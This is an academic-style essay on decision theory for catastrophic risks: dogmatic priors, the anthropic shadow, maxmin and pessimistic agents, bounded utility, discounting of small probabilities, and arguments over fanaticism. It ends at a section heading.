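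Leike and Hutter's theorem shows that universality alone doesn't protect an agent from being trapped by its fears, though it doesn't show that typical universal priors are dogmatic. The theorem relies on a programming language designed to make hell a simple hypothesis. Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such a language is unnatural, but point out that nobody has found a satisfactory test of which languages are natural. Requiring a language to have a short translation into some reference language only moves the problem to the choice of the reference.

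The obvious remedy for an agent that may be too afraid is to make it explore. Tor Lattimore designed a version of AIXI that does so, and its average performance eventually approaches the best possible, whatever universal prior it starts with. However, it must sometimes take actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap where rewards are low and there is little left to learn. Where real catastrophes are possible, an agent forced to explore will eventually try something fatal.

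Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, extend the theory to agents that regard themselves as part of the world they predict. They prove that if the hypotheses of a group of such agents include the truth, the group converges to a state in which each agent responds almost optimally to its own beliefs. This result doesn't by itself rule out lasting fear, because an agent with a dogmatic prior also responds optimally to its own beliefs.

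### Does survival count as evidence?

The agent in the first example learned from other people's safe outcomes. If the disaster would have killed everyone, including the agent, a safe record is less clearly evidence of safety, because nobody could have observed a different one. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that we therefore systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy observers. The "shadow" is the set of histories that nobody survives to see.

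Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, had made a similar argument about cosmic disasters. If intelligent life takes at least 4.6 billion years to appear, any observers will find that their planet has survived that long, even if catastrophes sterilise the typical cosmic neighbourhood every thousand years. Tegmark and Bostrom proposed a way to estimate an upper limit on the rate of such catastrophes that would avoid this bias.

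Ćirković and colleagues illustrate the effect with an event, such as a supervolcanic eruption, that has a 50% chance of happening in each period and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each time. In a given period, the chance of an eruption that humanity survives is 0.05, and the chance of no eruption is 0.5. Survivors will therefore find an eruption in about one in 11 of their past periods (0.05/0.55), although the true rate is 5.5 times as high.

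Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but argues that it answers the wrong question. It tells us what survivors would see if the risk were one half, but we need to know which risk is most likely given what they see. Suppose 11 periods have passed with one eruption and no extinction. If *P* is the chance of an eruption in each period, the probability of this history is

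11 × *P* × (1 − *P*)¹⁰ × 0.1.

The factor of 0.1, for surviving the eruption, is the same whatever *P* is, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The rest of the product is highest when *P* is 1 in 11, the observed frequency. The history is about 72 times as likely with that risk as with a risk of one half. Survivors tend to see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but their survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel.

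People who believe in the anthropic shadow might compare humanity to someone fishing with a net that has six-inch holes, who learns nothing about small fish from catching only large ones. Thomas replies that this depends on what else the person fishing knows. If somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, its large holes are good evidence that the pond has no small fish. Similarly, we may be able to look at the record only because we survived, but our survival would still be less likely if the risk were high. A Martian who would have existed whatever happened on Earth could use Earth's history to estimate the risk. Thomas argues that a human with the same information should reach the same estimate, since the only difference is that one knows "I am the human" and the other knows "I am the Martian".

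A defender of anthropic shadow could question how Thomas treats the evidence that one exists. He assumes that in ordinary situations people should match their credences to known chances, without first asking how likely they were to be born, and he expects this assumption to be controversial. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* argues that the two main principles for reasoning about one's own existence both lead to his conclusion. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, one reasons as if one were a random member of all the observers who ever exist. The *self-indication assumption* adds that one should give more weight to worlds with more observers.

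Suppose the Cold War had either a 90% or a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that as many people would live after it as before. Under self-sampling, the probability of finding oneself alive afterwards is 0.1 × ½ = 0.05 if the risk was 90% and 0.9 × ½ = 0.45 if it was 10%. Under self-indication, the expected number of people alive afterwards is also nine times as high if the risk was 10%. Under both principles, being alive afterwards favours the lower risk by 9 to 1, as humanity's survival would for an outside observer.

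The critics have the better argument. In the gamble above, a group facing a 1-in-100 risk of extinction each round would have only an 11% chance of surviving 219 rounds, so surviving that many is evidence that the risk is lower. Assuming our species is 200,000 years old, Thomas finds that its survival supports an annual extinction risk from natural hazards of 1 in 100 million about a million times more strongly than a risk of 7 in 100,000. Our survival is much weaker evidence about dangers that arose recently. Even if the shadow were real, it would only prevent survival from reassuring people who were already afraid, without giving anyone a reason to become more afraid.

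### Paying to avoid free information

A maxmin agent ranks options by their lowest expected utility over a set of priors, so how fast it learns depends on the prior that takes the most evidence to overturn. If its credence in the 1-in-100 risk ranges from 1% to 99%, it needs 677 safe outcomes before it takes the gamble, compared with 219 for the agent with even credences. If the range includes every credence short of certainty, no number of safe outcomes is enough, because some prior in the set always requires more.

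Learning can also make this agent less certain. Suppose one coin is fair and another has an unknown bias, with a chance of heads that the agent puts anywhere between 10% and 90%. A bet pays 100 units if the two coins match. Whatever the bias, the fair coin has an even chance of matching the other, so the bet is worth 50 under every prior in the set. If the agent then learns that the fair coin landed heads, the coins match only if the other coin also lands heads, which has a chance of anywhere from 10% to 90%. The range is the same if the fair coin landed tails. Either result therefore lowers the bet's worst-case value from 50 to 10.

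Suppose the agent can have a sure 40 units instead of the bet. It prefers the bet before it hears how the fair coin landed, but afterwards it would take the 40, whichever way the coin landed. An agent that foresees this would give up as much as 10 units to avoid hearing the result. An expected-utility maximiser never has this problem, because it can always ignore free information and choose as it would have without it.

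A maxmin patient might also refuse a free genetic test. Suppose half of all people carry a certain gene and a drug harms either all carriers or all non-carriers, but nobody knows which. Before the test, the patient's chance of harm is exactly one half. After it, the chance could be almost anything, so a patient who was willing to take the drug might refuse it after either result, and might therefore refuse the test.

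### Consistent plans and the price of keeping them

An agent that changes its valuations in this way can also abandon its own plans. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Bet A pays 100 units if someone draws a red or green ball, and bet B pays 100 if they draw a blue or green one. In the worst case for A, no balls are green and A is worth 33. B is worth 67 whatever the mix, so the agent chooses B.

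The agent then learns that the ball isn't green. The chance that it is red now ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the chance that it is blue from 0 to 2/3. A is still worth at least 33, but B may be worth nothing, so the agent wants to switch to A. If the ball had been green, both bets would have paid the same. So the agent prefers B beforehand, but never prefers it after learning whether the ball is green. It would pay up to 33 units in advance to stop itself from switching.

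*Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) shows that a maxmin agent avoids such reversals exactly when it updates each prior in its set separately by Bayes' rule and the set is *rectangular*. A set is rectangular if combining any prior's probabilities for what the agent will learn next with any priors' probabilities for what happens after that always gives another prior in the set. Any set can be enlarged until it is rectangular.

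In the urn, the chance of green ranges from zero to two thirds, and the chance of red, if the ball is not green, ranges from one third to 1. A rectangular set must include every combination of the two, so the chance of red ranges from one ninth to 1, even though the agent has been told that exactly a third of the balls are red. B's lowest value falls from 67 to zero, so the agent chooses A from the start and never changes its mind. With the two coins, making the set rectangular means the matching bet is worth only 10 before the agent learns anything. The agent therefore takes the sure 40 and no longer pays to avoid hearing the result.

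The repair makes the agent consistent by making it more pessimistic from the start. It also depends on knowing in advance what information will arrive and in what order, because a set of priors that is rectangular for one order may not be for another. Epstein and Schneider concede that requiring consistency may be limiting, but argue that without it a theory can't predict behaviour unless it also explains how the agent's earlier and later selves settle their disagreement.

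The agent could also keep its original set and stick to B. But suppose B had paid only for blue and A only for red. The agent would then have preferred A from the start and stuck to it. Once it knows the ball isn't green, it faces the same choice between red and blue in both cases, yet it chooses differently because of what a green ball would have paid.

In *The ambiguity aversion literature* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to consequences of this kind. They argue that treating Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs and aversion to information, which most economists would consider absurd. As a simpler explanation, they suggest that people learn to avoid unknown odds in daily life, where someone may be manipulating the odds, and then misapply the habit in experiments.

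Defenders have questioned whether the examples are absurd. Some people decline genetic tests or avoid checking their investments, and an agent that knows it will change its mind can plan around that. These replies support a theory that describes how people behave, but they are less convincing for a rule meant to tell a government how to handle catastrophic risks. A government that refuses free information about a danger needs a better justification than the fact that some patients decline tests. An agent might still keep the habit for dealing with threats, since Pascal's mugger does manipulate the odds.

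### A pessimist with a mentor

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) design a fearful agent that learns from someone less fearful. It starts with a prior over many models of the world and updates them by Bayes' rule. At each step, it selects models, starting with the most probable, until they together hold more than a set share β of its credence (95%, for example). It then chooses the policy whose worst-case expected reward across those models is highest.

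Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it can let a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe, choose its next action. It first picks a world-model and a model of the mentor at random according to its current credences. It defers to the mentor if the mentor would do better in that world than the agent's own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, or if every available policy has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls towards zero.

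Their main safety result uses the same kind of hell as the dogmatic prior. Let *E* be some event that has never happened. The true model of the world has a copy that matches it until *E* happens and then gives zero reward forever. No observation before *E* can tell the two apart, so the copy's credence stays a fixed fraction of the true model's. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the models the agent considers, and any action that causes *E* has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. If the mentor causes *E* and the rewards continue, the agent learns that the copy was wrong.

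The probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time by its own choice is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(*c* × *w*),

where *w* is the prior probability of the true model and *c* is the copy's prior probability as a fraction of *w*. The designers do not have to describe *E* or even think of it. But the guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If *w* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.001, the agent needs a β of 0.999999 for a 99% guarantee, while a β of 0.95 guarantees nothing. Letting the mentor act for a while first can help by raising the agent's credence in the true model.

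In the case with two possible risks, the mentor's experience can replace the agent's own. If those are the only two models, an agent with β = 0.95 drops the 1-in-100 risk after 293 safe outcomes. With β = 0.999 it takes 688, and with β = 0.5 it takes one. These agents drop the risk far earlier than an expected-utility maximiser would accept the gamble, because the pessimistic rule ignores models outside the share of credence set by β. An agent with β = 0.95 can therefore ignore a model that predicts extinction even if it gives that model 4% credence.

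The theorem also assumes that the true model is among those the agent considers, and that those models can detect whether *E* has occurred. The agent can be computed only in very simple cases. Cohen and Hutter have given it a way out of the dogmatic trap, but because it avoids unprecedented events, good or bad, it depends on the mentor to judge which new things are safe and to try them first. The agent will keep its fears if the mentor is too timid, and a reckless mentor may cause the catastrophe himself.

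### Assuming the worst only of what cannot be learned

*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, limits pessimism in another way. The agent has a prior over hypotheses, but each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. To evaluate a policy, the agent finds the policy's worst expected result within each hypothesis and averages these results, weighted by the prior.

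For example, suppose an agent considers the hypothesis that every second digit in a sequence is zero and the others can be anything. As it gains confidence in this hypothesis, it learns to predict the zeros and expects the worst only of the remaining digits. It could similarly learn that the chance of having a stroke in the next few seconds is below some small limit, and continue acting normally. Kosoy says that under this theory, an agent assumes the worst only about things that are unknowable, not merely unknown.

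She also argues that infra-Bayesianism avoids a false assumption in ordinary Bayesian theories. Solomonoff induction works well if the universe is simple, but no computer can carry it out, so a simple universe could not contain an agent that uses it. To use a version it could run, a real agent would have to assume that the whole universe is easy to compute, which is false. An infra-Bayesian agent needs to assume only that the universe has some simple, easily computed properties that the agent can exploit.

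This answers the complaint that worst-case reasoning leads to paralysis, since most everyday dangers have limits that an agent can learn. It does not answer Leike and Hutter's objection, because the agent still needs a prior over hypotheses. If that prior gives most of its weight to the hypothesis that any departure from routine leads to hell, the agent will keep to the routine and never discover that the hypothesis is wrong.

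## Ways to limit the weight of remote catastrophes, and their costs

Learning can correct an agent's probabilities, but an expected-utility maximiser whose utilities have no lower limit remains a negative fanatic whatever it learns. To avoid this, the agent has to change how it values outcomes or how it combines those values with probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that every way of doing so has unwelcome consequences.

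### Fifty thousand good trades

In their main example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 0.999, then to exchange that for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and reduces its probability by only 0.1%, so each seems well worth taking. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than 1 chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

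The trades also work in reverse, with suffering in place of happy life. Suppose a woman has less than 1 chance in 10²¹ of suffering for 10^50,000 years. She can cut the duration by nine tenths if she lets the probability rise by about a thousandth of its current value. That looks like an excellent deal, and so does every later trade on the same terms. After 50,000 trades, she is certain to suffer for a year, though without them she would almost certainly not have suffered at all.

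Beckstead and Thomas prove that any ranking of prospects must have at least one of three unwelcome features. For losses, they are:

- *Negative recklessness*, which is nearly the same as negative fanaticism. For any sure loss and any probability above zero, some larger loss at that probability is worse, so the woman may be right to make every trade.
- *Negative timidity*. At some point, a loss with a slightly higher probability is at least as bad as any other loss with a slightly lower one, however large the other loss is. The woman should refuse at least one trade of this kind.
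- *Non-transitive preferences*. Each trade is an improvement, but the end is no better than the beginning.

To see why, suppose an agent has transitive preferences and isn't timid. For any sure loss, some larger loss with a slightly lower probability is worse, and some still larger loss with a slightly lower probability again is worse than that. Finitely many such steps bring the probability down from 1 to any positive figure, however small. By transitivity, the tiny chance of a huge loss at the end is worse than the sure loss at the beginning, which is negative fanaticism. The proof doesn't assume that the agent maximises expected utility.

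Beckstead and Thomas say little about giving up transitivity, though they think their results could reasonably make someone take that option more seriously. An agent with intransitive preferences would be open to circular trades that lose it money. Most of the debate is therefore about whether an agent can sensibly be timid.

### A floor under utility

An expected-utility maximiser can avoid negative fanaticism only if its utility has a lower limit. If no disaster can reduce its utility by more than *M* units, the agent will never give up more than *pM* units to remove a probability *p* of a disaster.

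Buchak's rule still needs a limit. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, if the rule gives a loss any positive weight, however small, a large enough loss can dominate the decision.

Bounded utility satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Suppose an agent's utility depends on the number of deaths, *n*, in this way:

*u*(*n*) = −*n*/(*n* + *K*), where *K* is 10 billion.

Utility approaches −1 as the number of deaths grows but never reaches it. A one-in-a-million chance of any disaster therefore lowers expected utility by at most a millionth of a unit, about as much as 10,000 certain deaths would. If the chance is one in a trillion, the agent will not accept even one certain death to remove it.

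When the stakes are much larger than *K*, utility is near its floor, and an agent designed not to panic about remote disasters becomes reckless about probable ones. Suppose the agent can accept a trillion deaths for certain or take a gamble with a 1% chance of no deaths and a 99% chance of 10²⁰. The trillion deaths have a utility of −0.9901 and the gamble has an expected utility of −0.9900, so the agent gambles, although this raises the expected number of deaths about 100 million times. It also prefers a 49.5% chance of 10²⁰ deaths to a 50% chance of a trillion.

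Lowering the floor reduces the agent's strange appetite for risk, but only by giving remote catastrophes more weight. If we raised *K* to 10³⁰, the agent would never face a choice near the floor, but a one-in-a-million chance of a large enough disaster could then count as much as 10²⁴ certain deaths.

Beckstead and Thomas find a floor for bad outcomes less plausible than a ceiling for good ones, because an extra year of a terrible life doesn't seem less terrible when many came before it. A defender of the floor can answer that it describes the agent's attitude to risk, so a trillion deaths may still be exactly a thousand times as bad as a billion. This answer avoids the odd claim that additional suffering matters less, but the agent still takes the same gambles.

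### Deaths in another galaxy

A bounded agent's choices can also depend on distant events that it cannot affect. Suppose the agent above learns that 10 trillion people died long ago in another galaxy. If its utility depends on the total number of deaths, that utility is now much closer to the floor. One more death matters far less to the agent than before, but a large disaster loses a smaller share of its weight than a single death does. The agent will therefore accept about 10 million certain deaths, instead of 10,000, to remove a one-in-a-million chance of a large enough disaster.

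Uncertainty about distant events can have even stranger effects. In a case adapted from Beckstead and Thomas, there is a 50% chance that 10¹⁷ people will die in another galaxy, whatever the agent does. The agent must choose between two policies for its own galaxy.

| | Distant disaster (probability 50%) | Rare accident (probability 1 in 2 million) | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the other galaxy | 10¹⁷ | 0 | 0 |
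| Deaths here under policy B | 0 | 10¹⁷ | 0 |
| Deaths here under policy C | 10²³ | 0 | 0 |

Policy C kills a million times as many people as policy B and is a million times as likely to do so. But the deaths under C occur only when the distant disaster has already brought the agent's utility close to the floor, so they lower expected utility by about 0.00000005 units. The deaths under B lower it by ten times as much, so the agent chooses C, though it would choose B without the other galaxy.

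An upper limit on utility leads to similar choices about good outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians describe a long and happy past but cannot quite rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. One policy would benefit everyone alive if the history is true, and another would benefit a few people if it is false. If the history is true, the world is already so near the upper limit that further benefits add little utility. So a bounded agent, though it avoids one kind of long shot, may take another by choosing the policy that helps only if the conspiracy theory is correct.

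An agent may also be unsure whether utility should have a limit. Beckstead and Thomas consider someone who divides her credence among several moral theories, each of which ranks prospects by its own expected utility. Suppose she also maximises expected utility, and she prefers one option to another whenever all the theories rank it at least as high and one ranks it higher. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that her utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' functions:

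*u* = α₁*u*₁ + α₂*u*₂ + … + α_*n* *u*_*n*, with every weight above zero.

Suppose someone evaluates an outcome by adding up its value under each moral theory, weighted by her credence in that theory. If one theory has no limit on how bad an outcome can be, and more deaths are also worse under the others, the sum has no lower limit either, so even a slight credence in a fanatical theory makes her a fanatic. She could avoid this by acting only on the theory she finds most credible, but then a tiny shift in credence could reverse all her choices. She would probably do better to reject the demand that she treat moral doubt exactly like doubt about facts such as the weather.

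### Ignoring small probabilities

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended this idea more recently. Small-probability discounting appeals to people who think a trillion deaths are a thousand times as bad as a billion, but don't want to give up everything to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of a trillion deaths.

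Ignoring small probabilities requires choosing a threshold. Suppose an agent ignores probabilities below 1 in 100,000 but has no lower limit on utility. It will give up nothing to avoid a 0.9-in-100,000 chance of any disaster, but almost anything to avoid a 1.1-in-100,000 chance of a bad enough one. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that any threshold would rule out all the objectionable long shots without also ruling out acceptable ones. One reply is that the threshold is vague, just as there is no exact number of grains that makes a heap. This makes the boundary less arbitrary, but the agent still has to treat two nearly equal probabilities very differently somewhere in the vague region.

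The rule also depends on how the agent describes a risk. A flood with a probability of 1 in 50,000 is above the threshold, but the agent could divide it into 1,000 floods of slightly different depths, each with a probability of 1 in 50 million. If the agent ignores each of these, it ignores the whole flood. The philosopher Pietro Cibinel has raised the related problem that some lotteries have only improbable outcomes, and it would be wrong to ignore all of those outcomes.

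Beckstead and Thomas propose a fix called *tail discounting*. The agent orders an option's possible outcomes from worst to best and sets aside a fixed probability at each end, say the worst and best 1 in 100,000. It compares options by what is left and uses the ends only to break ties. Dividing the flood by depth no longer affects the comparison, because all the depths stay together at the bad end.

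Tail discounting also answers part of an objection from Yoaav Isaacs, who argued that ignoring small probabilities conflicts with dominance. Suppose two alarms cost the same and both detect fires, but one also detects a gas leak that has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the city. An agent that ignores the leak is indifferent between the alarms. A tie-breaking rule would make it choose the better alarm, but if that alarm costs a cent more, the options no longer tie and the agent buys the cheaper one.

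Even with the repair, the agent has odd preferences near the threshold. It would rather risk 10⁸⁰ deaths at a probability just below the threshold than one death at a probability just above it, however close the two probabilities are. An agent with bounded utility will also accept a larger disaster in exchange for a slightly lower probability, but only when both disasters are enormous.

### A million risks that nobody counts

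Small risks add up. Suppose an agent ignores any probability of one in a million or less, and someone offers it a dollar to accept a one-in-a-million chance of death. It accepts. If it accepts a million such offers, its chance of dying is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000,

or about 63%. At each step, the agent ignored the risk.

The agent could instead assess the whole series as one policy. A 63% chance of death is far above the threshold, so it would stop early. This works when the agent knows how many offers will come, but it must then decide which choices to group. If it groups all the risks it will take in its life, the total is probably above any reasonable threshold and it can ignore almost nothing. If it judges each risk alone, it may accept a series that is nearly certain to kill it. The problem is worse when a million different people each accept a one-in-a-million chance of destroying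 the same city, because none of them controls the total.

Petra Kosonen argues that discounting exposes an agent to a *money pump*, a sequence of choices that leaves it worse off than another available sequence. The problem arises because a risk can cross the threshold as the agent learns more. Suppose an agent ignores the worst 1% of cases, and will be offered $100 to take a 1.5% risk of death if a coin lands heads. Before the toss, the plan to accept carries a 0.75% risk of death, which the agent ignores. After heads, the risk is 1.5%, and the agent wants to refuse. It might therefore pay a dollar before the toss to commit to accepting, then pay more after heads to escape the commitment.

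As with the maxmin agent's bets on the urn, the agent could avoid the trap by keeping to its original plan, but its choice would then depend on events that did not happen. Expected-utility maximisers don't have this problem when there are finitely many outcomes, whether or not their utility functions are bounded.

### The case for accepting fanaticism

Given these costs, some philosophers think we should accept fanaticism. One argument for doing so considers the risk to each person. Suppose there are a million towns of 1,000 people. Under one policy, a storm will destroy exactly one town, and each is equally likely to be hit. Under another, a storm has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every town and will otherwise destroy none. Every resident has a one-in-a-million chance of dying under either policy. If only individuals' prospects matter, the policies are equally bad, so 1,000 certain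 deaths are as bad as a one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths. The same reasoning works for any number of towns, and a slightly larger disaster would be worse than the certain deaths.

The argument is hard to resist for anyone who thinks a policy can only be worse if it is worse for somebody. But accepting it also means giving no weight to whether people die together. An official might reasonably accept the loss of one town to rule out the loss of every town, because if every town were lost, nobody would be left to rebuild. Even if we set aside the effects on survivors, it isn't obviously irrational to want at least some people to stay alive.

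Another argument for fanaticism relies on *separability*, the principle that distant events we cannot affect, such as those in the distant galaxies, should never change how we rank our options. If this is true, an agent must not choose policy C over policy B in the table above. Given that a much higher probability of many more deaths is always worse, separability rules out timidity and so leads to fanaticism. Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) shows that the full principle cannot be true if the total number of deaths is all that matters.

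His proof uses *stochastic dominance*. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every possible outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of doing at least that well, and for some outcomes a higher chance. It is hard to see why anyone would prefer the dominated option. The following lotteries are a version of Russell's with deaths in place of happy lives. Someone tosses a bonus coin once and tosses another coin until it lands heads. The columns show the bonus coin's result and the toss on which the other coin lands heads.

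| Lottery | Heads, 1 | Heads, 2 | Heads, 3 | Tails, 1 | Tails, 2 | Tails, 3 | and so on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 | … |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | … |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| X and Y together | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |

W has a 1/2 chance of 2 deaths, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. X has the same probabilities with one fewer death in each case: a 1/2 chance of 1, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 7 and so on. X is therefore better than W, and so is Y. By separability, X in one galaxy and Y in the other must be better than W in both. But however the coins land, as many people die with W in both galaxies as with X in one and Y in the other.

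So a fanatic's choices must also depend on distant events in some cases. Russell notes that the fanatic can limit separability to prospects with finitely many outcomes, which avoids the contradiction and still supports fanaticism. He asks what could justify this limit, since the reason to believe separability was that distant events are irrelevant, however many outcomes a prospect has. A fanatic can fairly answer that many rules for finite quantities fail for infinite ones. Bounded utility violates separability even in a table with only three columns, so in practice it has the larger problem.

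### Wilkinson's research trip

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism with an argument about how an agent should treat what it might learn. Suppose an agent doesn't prefer some long shot to a safe option. As Russell explains the argument, if the agent is uncertain enough about how well life went in some remote place, such as the ancient Indus Valley, the long shot together with the valley stochastically dominates the safe option together with the valley. The agent must then prefer the long shot once the valley is included.

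Now suppose the agent could spend years finding out exactly what happened in the valley. If known facts about the distant past do not affect its ranking, it will stop preferring the long shot whatever it discovers. Wilkinson thinks that it should skip the research and adopt the judgement it would reach anyway. An agent that rejects fanaticism cannot do this, and he finds that more absurd than fanaticism.

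Russell shows that the principle behind this reasoning conflicts with fanaticism. An agent that follows it must not prefer one option to another if it knows it would lose that preference whatever it learned. An agent that minimises expected deaths might face lottery W, whose expected number of deaths is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + …, which is infinite. W is therefore worse than each of its possible outcomes. Lottery V uses a separate coin and kills one more person than W would for the same number of tosses. W dominates V, so the agent prefers W. But once the agent learns V's outcome, it compares a finite number of deaths with W's infinite expectation, so it prefers V whatever that number is.

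### A swap the fanatic always accepts

Someone could use these preferences to make the agent choose badly. Suppose the agent faces W. A stranger tosses V's coin, sees the result, and offers to replace W with the number of deaths that V gives. The agent accepts however the coin lands, because it prefers any known number of deaths to W. In effect, it exchanges W for V. W has the same probabilities as V but with one death fewer, so the agent would have done better to refuse every offer.

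Foreseeing this does not help the agent. It knows that it will accept the swap, and it prefers W to V, so it would let someone break a leg to prevent the stranger from making the offer. Yet it could have had W without the broken leg by refusing the swap. Any negative fanatic can fall into such a trap if the successive disasters are bad enough.

The bounded agent with *K* = 10 billion avoids this problem because it considers W about as bad as 33 certain deaths. It accepts the swap if V results in 17 deaths or fewer and otherwise keeps W.

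A fanatic could decide in advance to refuse and stick to that. But once the coin has landed, they would have to choose the option they consider worse because of a plan they no longer agree with. They could instead accept that even a rational agent may be unable to coordinate infinitely many possible choices. This defence is reasonable if there are strong independent grounds for fanaticism, but less persuasive if those grounds depend on principles that also fail when there are infinitely many outcomes.

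### Small probabilities and small differences

So far, we have compared a sure loss with a small chance of disaster. Real precautions usually reduce a risk that is already substantial. For example, a safety measure might lower the chance of a disaster from 10.0001% to 10%, a difference of only one in a million.

A rule that limits the weight of small probabilities may not limit the weight of small differences in probability. Suppose a measure lowers the chance of a disaster from 10.0001% to 10%. Tail discounting ignores the worst 1 in 100,000 cases whether or not the agent adopts the measure, so the difference between the two probabilities stays almost the same. If the disaster is bad enough, the agent will accept any finite sacrifice to adopt the measure.

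Bounded utility also sets no fixed limit on how many certain deaths an agent will accept to avert an unlikely catastrophe. In the earlier example, if *m* people have already died elsewhere, the agent will accept up to about *p* × (*K* + *m*) certain deaths to remove a small probability *p* of a sufficiently large disaster, and this number grows without limit as *m* grows. As *m* grows, each certain death removes a smaller share of the utility left above the floor, while the disaster would still remove nearly all of it.

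Someone who finds fanaticism absurd may therefore want a stronger rule, such as *general anti-fanaticism*. An agent who follows this rule would always rather save 1,000 people for certain than reduce the chance of a further disaster by one in a million, however many people the disaster would kill. The rule matches many people's intuitions, but it leads to circular preferences.

In one thought experiment, an urn holds a million numbered balls. Someone will draw one, and a billion people will die whichever ball it is. The agent can change the policy one step at a time. Step 1 saves 1,000 people whatever happens, but adds a billion deaths if the draw is ball 1. Step 2 saves another 1,000 whatever happens, but adds a billion deaths if the draw is ball 2. The agent repeats this for every remaining ball.

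By the agent's rule, every step is an improvement because it saves 1,000 people for certain and raises the chance of a further disaster by only one in a million. After a million steps, the agent has saved 1,000 × 1,000,000 = 1 billion people whichever ball comes up, but it has also added a billion deaths to the outcome for each ball. The same number of people die as at the beginning, so the agent prefers the final policy to the original even though their results are identical.

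The same argument works for any fixed benefit and any fixed probability, as long as every outcome can be improved. An agent could avoid this conclusion if it considered some outcomes so good that it didn't care about improving them further, but few people would be indifferent to saving another life just because enough good things had already happened.

If all the policies in the circle are available at once, the agent has no acceptable choice, because it prefers some other policy to each one. This problem doesn't depend on anyone exploiting the agent through a series of trades. A defender of the rule can point out that such exploitation is unlikely, because the circle takes a million steps, or a quadrillion for an agent with a threshold of 1 in 10¹⁵.

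Tail discounting and bounded utility avoid this circle because they let small differences matter a great deal in some situations, which is also why they don't satisfy everyone who dislikes fanaticism.

### A range of permissible attitudes

If full fanatics can end up with dominated plans and general anti-fanatics with circular preferences, rationality may allow a range of attitudes between them. According to Russell, Christian Tarsney has defended an austere theory of this kind, in which stochastic dominance is the only requirement on choices under risk. Under this theory, many long shots and safe options are incomparable, and an agent may choose either.

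A more demanding *permissivism* also prohibits plans that are dominated as a whole. It allows an agent to maximise any bounded utility function that always ranks better outcomes higher, or to have no settled preference about some extreme choices, as long as earlier decisions constrain later ones. For instance, an agent with no preference between options A and B may swap A for B, but may not then swap B for a slightly worse version of A.

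On this view, it is easier for an agent to resemble a fanatic than a general anti-fanatic. For any finite list of options, some bounded utility function ranks them just as expected value would, because its limits can be set far beyond the outcomes on the list. But no consistent agent can rank the policies with the numbered balls as a general anti-fanatic does, even though they are also a finite list.

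Jacob Barrett defends *moderation*, the rejection of fanaticism. He argues that some objections to moderation apply only to its less plausible versions, and that the rest apply to fanaticism too. Russell's results about separability support the second claim. However, bounded utility can favour 10²⁰ probable deaths over a trillion certain ones, a choice that a fanatic who minimises expected deaths would never make.

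The permissive view provides little guidance on how much to spend on a remote danger. Under this view, an agent with *K* = 10 billion and one with *K* = 10³⁰ are both rational, though they may disagree completely about the amount. Someone who believes there is a correct amount will have to argue for it on moral grounds.

### What a consistent agent has to give up

Bounded expected utility is coherent in a strong sense. As Russell notes, it respects stochastic dominance, and it satisfies the principle about learning that fanaticism violates. An agent who adopts it still has to choose what kind of limit to place on utility.

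One way is to limit the utility of the world as a whole, as in the example with *K*. Saving enough lives in one galaxy can then always offset deaths in another, but events in the other galaxy affect choices in this one. Another way is to give each galaxy its own limited utility and add the utilities together. The agent can then ignore distant events when ranking its options, even if it is uncertain about them. But because each galaxy's utility is limited, a large loss in one may be too great for any improvement in the other to offset.

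A single function of total lives can ignore known distant events and have limits at both ends if the total can't be negative. Russell considers *u*(*n*) = −2^(−*n*), where *n* is the number of happy lives. Adding a million lives elsewhere multiplies every utility by the same positive number, so the ranking of options doesn't change, and utility stays between −1 and 0 when *n* is zero or more. But if *n* can be negative, to represent unhappy lives, utility has no lower limit and the agent becomes a negative fanatic. The function 2^*n* has a lower limit but no upper limit, so it makes the agent fanatical about gains.

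Russell proves that this problem is not specific to the formula. Suppose an agent respects stochastic dominance and a version of Savage's sure-thing principle, and ignores known distant events. Suppose also that changes in one place can always be offset in another, and that the agent can compare a coin toss between a good and a bad outcome with the status quo. The agent must then be fanatical about gains, losses or both. If it keeps all these principles, it can cap what it would give up to avoid a remote catastrophe only if it is willing to give up any sure good for a remote chance of a good enough paradise.

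## Telling caution from irrational fear

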